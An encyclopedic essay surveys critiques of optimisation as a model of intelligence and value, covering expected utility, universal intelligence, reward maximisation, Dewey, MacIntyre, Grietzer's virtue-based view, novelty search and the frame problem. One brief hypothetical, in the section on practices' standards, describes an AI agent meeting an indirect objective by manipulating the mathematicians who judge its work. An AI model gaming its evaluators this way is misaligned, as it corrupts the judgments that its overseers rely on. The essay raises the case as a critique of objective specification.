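# Critiques of optimisation as a model of intelligence and human value

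## What it means to model intelligence and value as optimisation

To optimise is to choose the option that scores highest on a stated objective, from a set of options and within given constraints. Engineers optimise the shape of a wing, and economists describe shoppers and firms as if they optimised their spending. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have also used the idea as a general model of the mind. On this view, a being is intelligent if it is good at finding actions that serve its goals, and it values whatever its choices tend to maximise. Philosophers, sociologists and cognitive scientists have objected to nearly every part of that model.

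### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides an optimisation problem into decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are whatever the decision-maker can set. The objective function gives each possible setting a score, which the optimiser tries to maximise or minimise. The constraints rule out some settings. The remaining settings form the feasible set, and the solution is the one with the best score.

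A commuter might have four ways of getting to work, count each minute of travel as a cost of 20 pence, and have to arrive within an hour of leaving.

| Route | Time | Money | Total cost at 20p a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 min | £9.00 | £14.00 |
| Train | 35 min | £5.00 | £12.00 |
| Bus | 50 min | £2.50 | £12.50 |
| Bicycle | 65 min | £0.00 | £13.00 (over the hour) |

The constraint rules out the bicycle, and the train costs the least of the remaining three. That result depends on valuing a minute at 20 pence. If a minute is worth less than about 17 pence, the bus beats the train, and if it is worth more than 40 pence, the car does. The commuter, or somebody acting for the commuter, has to supply this value because the calculation doesn't determine it.

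When outcomes are uncertain, an optimiser compares options by their expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that one train in five gets stuck and takes 60 minutes, which raises its cost to £17. The train's expected cost is then 0.8 × £12 + 0.2 × £17 = £13, so the bus is now the better choice. When the numbers represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome, the objective function is called a utility function, and the weighted average is expected utility.

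Much of machine learning has the same form. Laufer and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data. The decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, there are no constraints, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared errors. Training a large model involves far more variables, but the designers still choose a measure of error and an algorithm reduces it.

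### Dantzig's planning problem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

A person can easily compare four routes, but not every way of assigning 70 people to 70 jobs, because there are more than 10^100 of them. In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline describes the mathematician George Dantzig working on problems of this kind for the US Air Force at the Pentagon in the summer of 1947, with a desk calculator. Dantzig recalled that the people in charge claimed to have considered all the alternatives, which nobody could have done. In practice they relied on experience and set rules that narrowed the options, and he could find no direct relationship between the stated goal and the actions they chose.

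Dantzig's remedy was to write the goal as an objective function and the limits as linear inequalities. If a problem of this kind has a best plan, normally at least one corner of the feasible region is a best plan. His simplex algorithm therefore moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the score as it goes, and stops when no neighbour is better. Laufer and colleagues point out that other mathematicians and economists, in both the United States and the Soviet Union, also took up large-scale planning under limited budgets during the war. To apply the method to industry or to a whole economy, Dantzig said, one only had to "change the names of the columns and the rows".

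Dantzig's method needs an objective function to start from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had asked when an agent's preferences can provide one, and they published their proof in that same year, 1947, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem is about preferences among gambles. In the form that textbooks now use, it has four axioms:

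- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. (Philosophers who think that some values have no common scale reject this.)
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers the train to the bus, and the bus to the bicycle, prefers the train to the bicycle.
- Continuity: if the bus ranks between the train and the bicycle, some lottery with the train and the bicycle as prizes is exactly as good as the bus.
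- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. An agent who prefers the train to the bus also prefers a coin toss between train and car to a coin toss between bus and car.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us assign the utilities. If the train has utility 1 and the bicycle 0, and the commuter is indifferent between the bus and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the train and a 30 per cent chance of the bicycle, then the bus has utility 0.7. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, the agent's preferences determine all the other utilities.

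The theorist assigns the train a utility of 1 because the commuter prefers it, so the number does not explain the preference. The theorem also assumes the axioms and does not show that a rational agent must obey them. People who think rational agents must do so usually rely on coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent who breaks the axioms can end up worse off by its own standards. Nor does the theorem limit what an agent may want, since even a preference for pain over pleasure can satisfy the axioms.

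### From rational choice to intelligence

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea of rationality that led to von Neumann and Morgenstern back to Aristotle, who remarked that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld advised maximising expected value, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. Some founders of AI research in the 1940s and 1950s wanted to imitate human thinking, but most of the field settled on rationality and judged a machine's intelligence by how well its actions could be expected to serve its objectives. In what Russell calls the standard model, people define the objective and the machine pursues it. He notes that control theory, operations research, statistics and economics use the same approach. Russell criticises this model because he thinks people can hardly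 ever state their real objectives completely and correctly.

The most ambitious attempt to turn the standard model into a definition came from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions by psychologists and took from them a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make "goals" precise they used a reward, a number that the environment sends to the agent at each step to indicate how well things are going. The agent's aim is then always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Their measure is

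$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule, of whatever kind, that takes the history so far and produces the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a series of coin tosses, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
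- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy version with two environments shows how the weights work. One has a complexity of 3 bits and therefore a weight of 1/8, and the other has 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which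 observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accept this, as they wanted a definition and left practical tests for later.

Legg and Hutter also accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. They therefore assume that intelligence consists in pursuing a given goal, and their formula does not show it. The formula's weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The choice of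 weights can change how agents rank. In the toy example, swapping the two weights puts the specialist ahead.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure that needs no reward signal. It starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the greater the optimisation power, which is the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal. If a bus company could draw up a million different timetables, and only ten are at least as good by its own standards as the one it adopts, the fraction is 1 in 100,000 and the optimisation power is about 16.6 bits. A commuter who picks the best of four routes exerts 2 bits.

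The measured amount of optimisation depends on what one expects to happen without the optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, makes this explicit with a default probability distribution over outcomes. Readers raised some of the better objections in the comments on *measuring optimization power*. A fool who knows the password to a huge abandoned bank account can bring about more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him cleverer. Another reader compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts for less, yet this task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only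 to a mind that spots the short solution at once, and that someone testing random strings would find it harder. In answering the point about music, he also concedes that bits of optimisation do not track what people ordinarily mean by a difficult achievement. He defines intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and the bits do not measure efficiency.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Its "reward hypothesis", which the lecture slides *Reward 2022* credit to Richard Sutton, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Reward is enough*, by four DeepMind researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), makes a stronger claim, about abilities. On this view, perception, language and other abilities would be by-products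 of maximising one quantity and would not need to be designed separately. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger needs perception to find nuts, planning to store them, memory to recover them, and enough social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are. Even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might, in a rich enough world, have to learn about tides and persuade people to help.

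Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and which came up with new openings and surprising shapes on the board. This is evidence that one signal can produce many skills, though in a game with exact rules and an undisputed winner. They conjecture that the same is true in the wider world, but don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, since its main support is that known solutions are consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to Homo economicus, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison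 with behaviourism and answered that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build up and use internal states.

### Four claims that critics often run together

These writers all talk about maximising, but they make at least four different claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

- Minds in fact optimise. Somewhere in the brain a process scores the options and selects the highest. This is a claim about mechanism, and psychologists can test it.
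- Ideally rational agents would optimise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports this for anyone who accepts the axioms as requirements of reason.
- Optimisation is a useful description. A model in which people or animals maximise something predicts what they do, whatever goes on inside them.
- People and institutions ought to be run this way. Dantzig held this about air force planning. Tinline uses the phrase "social optimization" for the belief that it can transform society as a whole.

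Evidence about one of these claims bears on the others less than either side tends to assume. If an experiment finds that shoppers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, that counts against the idea that shoppers optimise, but someone who thinks they should optimise can say that the shoppers were being irrational. Even if people mostly satisfice, taking the first option that is good enough, a hospital may still do well to schedule its operating theatres with Dantzig's algorithm, and its success would not be evidence about how surgeons think. Laufer and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate models that describe an agent's behaviour from models that dictate a decision, and they limit their ethical criticism to the second kind.

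Defenders also fail to separate different kinds of claim. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that intelligence "can be understood as" serving the maximisation of reward is a claim about how to describe intelligence. They also suggest that the hypothesis opens a path to general AI, which requires the stronger claim that a learning process that increases reward will actually produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Russell's standard model, by contrast, is a recipe for building machines. A route-finder built this way does search for the route that best meets its objective, whatever is true of human beings.

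### As-if optimisation, and the function that fits everything

The claim about description is the hardest to refute because it allows for as-if optimisation, in which behaviour fits the description of maximising something, whether or not the agent internally maximises anything. A thrown ball, for example, follows the path that (roughly speaking) minimises a quantity called the action, but nobody supposes that the ball compares paths. Milton Friedman defended economics on similar grounds in 1953. He wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and that the model is a good one if it predicts the shots.

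One problem with modelling behaviour as optimisation is that any behaviour maximises some function. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on Monday, drives on Tuesday, and on Wednesday walks to the wrong station and goes home. A function that gives 1 to what the commuter did each day and 0 to everything else they could have done gives them 3 out of a possible 3. Similarly, a stone that never moves maximises a function that gives 1 to staying still and 0 to moving.

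A critic cannot refute the model by finding a person who "isn't maximising anything", because anyone's behaviour can be described as maximising some function. But this gives the model's defenders little support. A function written afterwards to match what a person did doesn't predict what they will do next. It is also no evidence that the person scores options in their head, and it doesn't make muddled behaviour any more rational.

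Modelling behaviour as optimisation rules something out only if there are limits on the function being maximised. If the function must give each route one fixed number, whatever the day and whatever the alternatives, some behaviour no longer fits. A commuter who consistently prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the bicycle and the bicycle to the train would need a number for the train that is larger than itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are restrictions of this kind, so an agent can violate them. Silver and colleagues also restrict the function. They grant that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but call their own hypothesis "much stronger" because it says that the abilities should emerge from simple rewards that nobody designed to produce them. AlphaZero passes that test, since its designers fixed the reward before anyone knew which openings it would find.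 The squirrel example has not been tested this way. Satiation is a plausible guess at what squirrels maximise, but the people who made it already knew how squirrels behave.

Yudkowsky offers a rule for telling the two situations apart. Describing something as an optimiser is worthwhile if stating its goal and its power makes the whole account of its behaviour shorter. For a coin that always comes up heads, "it wants to come up heads" adds nothing to "it always comes up heads". For a strong chess player the gain is large, because an observer who cannot predict a single move can still predict who will win. The function that gives 1 to whatever the commuter did fails this test, because it is as long as the diary it was copied from. It is also useless as advice, because nobody can say which route gets the 1 until the commuter has taken it.

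## Goals that are not fixed before the activity begins

A commuter comparing four routes to the office must know the destination before comparing them, and the comparison cannot change it. Many intelligent activities begin without such a definite goal. A person who starts writing a novel or forming a friendship may have only a vague idea of what would make it a good one, and that idea changes as the novel or friendship develops.

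John Dewey, Alasdair MacIntyre and Peli Grietzer think that in many activities people have no settled preference to discover, because they work out what counts as success by taking part. This is a stronger claim than that people learn what they like by trying things, which optimisation can accommodate. If a diner orders Ethiopian food to find out whether she likes it, a decision theorist can say that she is gathering information about a taste she already has.

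### Dewey's ends-in-view and MacIntyre's practices

The American philosopher John Dewey used the term "ends-in-view" for the goals people set while already acting. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he remarked that people put up targets to make their shooting more meaningful, rather than shooting because there are targets. An archer who finds the target too easy can move it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he gave the example of a doctor who examines a patient, finds out what is wrong, and forms an idea of what recovery would mean for this person, rather than starting from an ideal of perfect health and calculating how to reach it.

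Dewey's main argument is that nobody can judge an end apart from its means. He retold Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought their mistake was to value the pork without regard to what it takes to produce it. A defender of optimisation can agree, since an objective function can score the whole outcome, including the burnt house. But the function must then specify how much a house is worth relative to a meal. Dewey thought that people work out such relative values by dealing with particular problems and living with the results. The commuter may have arrived at 20 pence a minute in this way, and a month of waiting for buses in the rain could change that figure.

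In *After Virtue* (1981) the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument about what he called practices. A practice is a shared activity, such as chess, farming or physics, whose standards of excellence people learn and revise by taking part in it. MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess because an adult gives sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child cares only about sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But the child may come to value the analytical skill and imagination that chess requires, and cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose. Sweets are an external good, which the child could get in other ways. The satisfaction of a well-planned attack is internal to chess, and MacIntyre thinks that only people with experience of the game can judge it.

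The chess example shows only that a person can acquire a new goal, because the rule for winning at chess is fixed. AlphaZero also played brilliantly when its only reward was for the result, so brilliant play does not require a player who values it for its own sake. Painting supports MacIntyre's argument better. He describes how European painters moved from the stylised faces of medieval saints to naturalistic likenesses, and how Rembrandt then combined the two in a way that earlier painters could not have conceived. An objective function for portraits written in 1300 would therefore have had no term for what Rembrandt achieved.

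### Tao on good mathematics

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) draws on MacIntyre to argue that "rational people don't have goals". He uses "goal" in a particular sense: an agent has a goal if it can evaluate outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them, and if the value of those outcomes normally determines what it does. He does not deny that people make plans, or that one can describe anything they do as maximising some function.

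Grietzer begins with a puzzle about the activities that make up a good life, such as a frank conversation between two friends. If the conversation is good only because they chose it for good reasons, it becomes a kind of ritual, whereas real friends talk in order to become closer. But if it is good only as a means to something else, it is hard to say what that could be, because frank conversations are a large part of friendship. He concludes that the friends are trying to take part well in something open-ended that they value.

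His most detailed example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. In *What Is Good Mathematics?*, Tao (2007) observes that mathematicians call many different things good, such as solving a problem, building a theory or finding a more elegant proof. An achievement may do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, so the overall quality of mathematics seems hopeless to judge. Tao then follows the history of Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975 with an intricate combinatorial argument. Hillel Furstenberg soon found a quite different proof using dynamical systems, Timothy Gowers later found another using Fourier analysis, and Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the prime numbers contain such sequences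 too.

Tao draws a "tentative conjecture" from this history. He suggests that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, so the separate criteria may all reflect a single quality. Mathematicians notice this quality as a hard-to-define sense that a piece of work is "on to something".

Grietzer argues that if mathematical work that is "on to something" reliably produces results that are good by many separate standards, this is evidence that mathematicians are sensing something real and worth valuing for itself. He thinks people already reason this way when they defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it led to, without meaning that the technology is all that makes it worthwhile. Someone looking for an objective function could instead take the strong theorems and elegant proofs as the things of value, and care about the sense of being on to something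 only as a guide to finding more of them.

Tao's remarks fit both interpretations. Grietzer concedes that one might split Tao's account into a utility function over achievements and a theory about which achievements cause which, though he calls the split artificial. He argues that "mathematical excellence" names something only if the best mathematics anyone can do now is also, roughly, the best way *within mathematics* to bring about more excellent mathematics later. This condition could turn out to be false, and exceptions are easy to invent. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician, Jacob Lurie, did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than any theorem. Grietzer needs such cases to be rare, but nobody seems to have measured how rare they are. Tao also warns that a consensus about where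 a field should go can leave it unbalanced if nobody corrects it in time.

### "Promote x x-ingly"

Grietzer sums up his view in the formula "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, by doing mathematics that others can build on, and someone who cares about honesty promotes honesty honestly. For qualities like honesty, he offers a decision rule that one can write as

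$$U(a) = f(h(a)) + g(H(a))$$

Here $h(a)$ is how honest the action $a$ is, and $H(a)$ is the total honesty expected from the agent's later actions if it does $a$. Both $f$ and $g$ have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is lower. Suppose $f$ gives present honesty up to 10 points and $g$ gives future honesty up to 3. A blunt truth might score 9 + 1 = 10. A tactful truth that makes later frankness easier might score 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent prefers it. A lie that guaranteed a lifetime of honesty would score perhaps 2 + 3 = 5, and more future honesty could not raise that score because $g$ is already at its limit.

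People who think that only results matter will find it perverse to refuse to tell one lie even when it would lead to much more honesty in future. Grietzer claims that refusing loses little in ordinary life, because there are nearly always honest ways to encourage honesty. In extraordinary cases, he thinks we should still want the agent to refuse, because "total future honesty" as calculated by an agent willing to lie for it is probably not the honesty we care about.

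He therefore claims that human flourishing is the wrong type of thing to maximise. He compares scientists who spread what they think is true by submitting research to scrutiny with scientists who also use propaganda, bribery and fraud. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the claim that a community that aimed only to maximise truth would end up using these methods too. When scientists only do good science, their mistakes have to get past other scientists before they can do much harm. The field's direction then depends on that whole process and less on any one person's theory of where it should go.

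Grietzer also argues that a quantity such as "overall philosophical excellence" makes sense only to someone working within philosophy. A philosopher can reasonably ask which of two research projects would do more for the subject. But a planner who wanted to maximise philosophical excellence across the universe would have to decide whether, if Aristotle's work is among the greatest, to set up thousands of isolated societies that each reproduce classical Greek philosophy. The planner would also have to decide whether repeats should count for less, or longer traditions for more. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, yet defining a utility function over possible worlds requires answering all of them. A defender could reply that a planner rarely has to choose between such worlds, so the arbitrary answers would do little harm. That reply is reasonable when the planner is a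 university, but less reassuring when it is an agent powerful enough to create such worlds. Grietzer, who writes about the design of AI systems, is worried about the second case.

### Whether a practice's standards are an objective

A defender of optimisation can say that a practice's standards are its objective. On this view, mathematicians who care about mathematical excellence are maximising it, and Grietzer has shown only that the function is complicated. Grietzer accepts much of this. He allows in a note that one can still describe such deliberation as maximising expected utility, with an unnatural-looking function that refers to complex relations between actions and outcomes. His own rule for honesty is an example, since an agent following it adds up two utilities and picks the action with the highest total.

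The dispute is therefore about whether anybody could state the function before the activity starts. Russell's standard model requires someone to do this. An agent given an indirect objective, such as producing whatever the best mathematicians of the future will approve of, could also succeed by influencing the mathematicians, for instance by educating them to admire its theorems. To prevent that, the objective would have to specify which ways of influencing mathematicians count as doing mathematics, and it would then contain most of what Grietzer means by a practice.

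The defender is right that it is useful to describe a great mathematician as an optimiser, even though the standard for good mathematics changes as the subject develops. An observer who cannot guess the mathematician's next theorem can still predict that other mathematicians will admire it, just as an observer of Yudkowsky's chess player can predict a win without predicting the moves.

Another objection is that a virtue cannot be a motive, because it is the policy that a motive produces. Intelligence lets an agent predict the consequences of each action, but the agent still needs a rule for using those predictions to choose. "Take the action whose predicted consequences score highest" is such a rule, and it works in any situation. "Be a loyal friend" seems only to describe the resulting behaviour. A programmer could list what a loyal friend does in each situation, but the list would grow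 with every situation the programmer thought of. Alternatively, the agent could behave loyally because it wants its friend's life to go well, but then its motive would be an ordinary goal.

Grietzer's rule for honesty answers part of this objection. Given a rating of how honest each available action is, the rule uses predictions to produce a choice in any situation. But somebody or something still has to recognise honesty in situations that nobody listed. Grietzer suggests that a language model could supply the first ratings and that experts could check whether further training improves them. He had not yet tried this when he applied for research money. Manifund's *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, the funding page for his project, describes a plan to "begin to substantiate" his claims empirically.

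### Searching for novelty

Computer scientists have tested a narrower claim, that aiming at a goal can be a poor way of reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, worked with evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by breeding candidate solutions. Normally a "fitness function" scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal, and the best candidates produce the next generation. Lehman and Stanley replaced this score with one for doing something new. They bred small neural networks that controlled simulated robots, using a method called NEAT, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds to them. For a robot in a maze, their novelty search works like this:

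1. The program runs each network in the population and records where its robot ends up.
2. It compares that position with those of the other robots in the population and with an archive of earlier positions, and calculates how novel it is.
3. If the novelty is above a set threshold, the position goes into the archive.
4. The networks with the most novel results reproduce, with random changes that can add neurons and connections.
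5. The program stops if a robot has reached the goal. Otherwise it continues with the new networks.

The novelty of a result $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In the maze, distance means the squared distance between two final positions. With $k$ set to 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops in an empty corner, 10, 11 and 12 units from its neighbours, scores about 122. The same behaviour scores lower as the archive fills up. A walking robot can at first score well by falling over in an unusual way, but once the archive contains several ways of falling, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

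For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran two other versions of NEAT with all other settings unchanged. One rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, and the other chose parents at random. The medium maze had a few misleading dead ends, and in the hard one the robot had to move far from the goal before it could reach it. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space.

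| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

(A later passage of the paper gives this figure as 4, not 3.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search for closeness needed about 56,000.

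In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than chance because some dead ends lie very near the goal. A robot that drives into one gets a high score. Its descendants have to move away from the goal to get out, but those that do score lower, so the program discards them and keeps breeding robots that drive into the same dead end. Lehman and Stanley compare this with a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. Novelty search gives no extra credit for a dead end near the goal, and once it has recorded a few robots there, it rewards those that go somewhere else.

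Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less likely anyone is to know which intermediate steps lead to it, and so to be able to reward them. One could object that their maze experiment simply used a bad objective, because a reward based on the length of the remaining route, instead of the straight-line distance to the goal, would not have favoured dead ends. But calculating that route requires solving the maze first.

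They also tried a harder task, in which a two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as possible. Its only two sensors registered whether each foot was on the ground. Novelty search compared the robots' positions second by second, while the alternative rewarded distance travelled. Over 50 runs each, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres and the search for distance averaged 2.88. Their best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres, and only three runs of the search for distance produced a walker that got beyond 4 metres. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling covers more distance than a clumsy first attempt at walking. The results of novelty search varied a lot, however, so a single run could easily do worse than a run of the search for distance.

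Human choice can also guide a search that has no fixed goal. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they liked from a screen of variants, and some arrived at recognisable images they had not set out to make. When researchers later gave the same algorithm these images as targets, it failed to find them again. Picbreeder is closer to Dewey's ends-in-view than the maze is, because its visitors decided what they were looking for as they went along.

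### The limits of novelty

Novelty search fails in the maze with missing walls because a robot that can leave the maze can reach a new place every time by driving off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley infer that novelty search needs a problem that restricts what a candidate can do, as walls and gravity do in their experiments. They expect it to have trouble with tasks such as classifying images, which have no such restrictions. Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one.

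A larger search space does not necessarily slow novelty search. In one test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, which made the number of possible behaviours enormous, and the search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as when it compared only final positions. The choice of description made more difference. When they counted two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, even on opposite sides of it, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The designers therefore helped the search by choosing to compare final positions, because solving a maze depends on position.

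Novelty is itself a score, and Lehman and Stanley write that their algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty". Their experiments show that the score guiding a search need not measure progress towards what the searcher wants, but not that intelligence can do without optimisation in the broad sense. The researchers still wanted robots that got through the maze, and they checked whether each one did. The program also never revised its measure of novelty. Lehman and Stanley admit that it could keep sending robots to slightly different spots on the floor forever, because each spot would be new, without producing anything of interest to a human observer. A machine could likewise add a new pair of large numbers every second without producing what Tao calls good mathematics.

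### Combining novelty with quality

Later researchers brought the objective back in a limited role. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. He solved the maze fastest by rewarding novelty alone, but got more exact solutions by also rewarding closeness to the goal. Work of this kind grew into a field called quality-diversity, in which researchers search for many solutions that are both good and different from each other.

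One of its standard methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the procedure. The designer chooses some features and divides their possible combinations into the cells of a grid. For walking robots, the features might be stride length and time spent off the ground. The program picks a robot from the grid, alters it slightly, and finds the cell where the new robot belongs. If the cell is empty, the program puts the new robot there. Otherwise, it keeps the better of the two. A slow hopper therefore competes only with other hoppers, and its descendants may turn out to be fast runners in another cell. The other common method, novelty search with local competition, uses an archive that grows during the search instead of a fixed grid (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

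These methods fit Lehman and Stanley's explanation of the maze results. A single ranking discards candidates that look poor now but could lead to better ones, while a grid keeps them by limiting which other candidates they compete with. But the designer still chooses the features and the measure of quality before the search begins. The program can fill the grid with things nobody foresaw, but unlike MacIntyre's painters, it cannot decide that the axes are wrong.

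Researchers now apply the approach beyond simulated robots. *DéjàQ* uses MAP-Elites to evolve a language model's training questions, searching for ones that are difficult but solvable. The questions change as the model learns, so part of the target moves during the activity here, though the rule for moving it stays the same. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to teach robots to handle objects, and *EliteReplay* (2026) uses it to maintain a variety of solutions during reinforcement learning.

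A language model can also judge what is new. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a system that evolves recommendations, the model compares each candidate with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is different enough to add. The researchers measured variety separately, as the average distance between recommendations in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Across eight scenarios the archive kept growing, but the average distance changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. According to *QD-Rec*, this is probably because the later recommendations were distinct ideas within the range that the archive already covered.

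## Deciding what is relevant before choosing

Before a commuter can compare four routes, somebody has to list them and decide to describe each by its time and price. The list might leave out walking, working from home and moving house, and the description might leave out the weather and the colour of the bus. Most of these omissions are sensible, but they are made before the calculation, which takes the list and the description as given.

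People do this so easily that they rarely notice it. AI researchers noticed when they tried to program it.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when many AI programs stored facts as sentences and used logic to draw conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a chair blue and then carries it into the garden. A program with these two rules can conclude that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the chair changed its colour.

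The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the programmer would have to write almost 100,000 such rules. Logicians eventually found good ways to state the general default that an action changes nothing unless there is reason to think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

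Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. A robot that knows only a few facts can check them all, but one that knows as much as a person would have to check an enormous number every time it moved its arm. If it checks only the facts that concern its goal, it will miss the fact that the spoon has moved.

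Daniel Dennett showed in his essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) why it doesn't help to have a robot check each fact for relevance, since it must examine a fact before it can ignore it. His robot must fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build another that sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

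The designers could instead give the robot rules about which facts matter, but which facts matter depends on the situation. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed. To apply the rules, the robot has to recognise its situation, and it can do that only from features it has already picked out as relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

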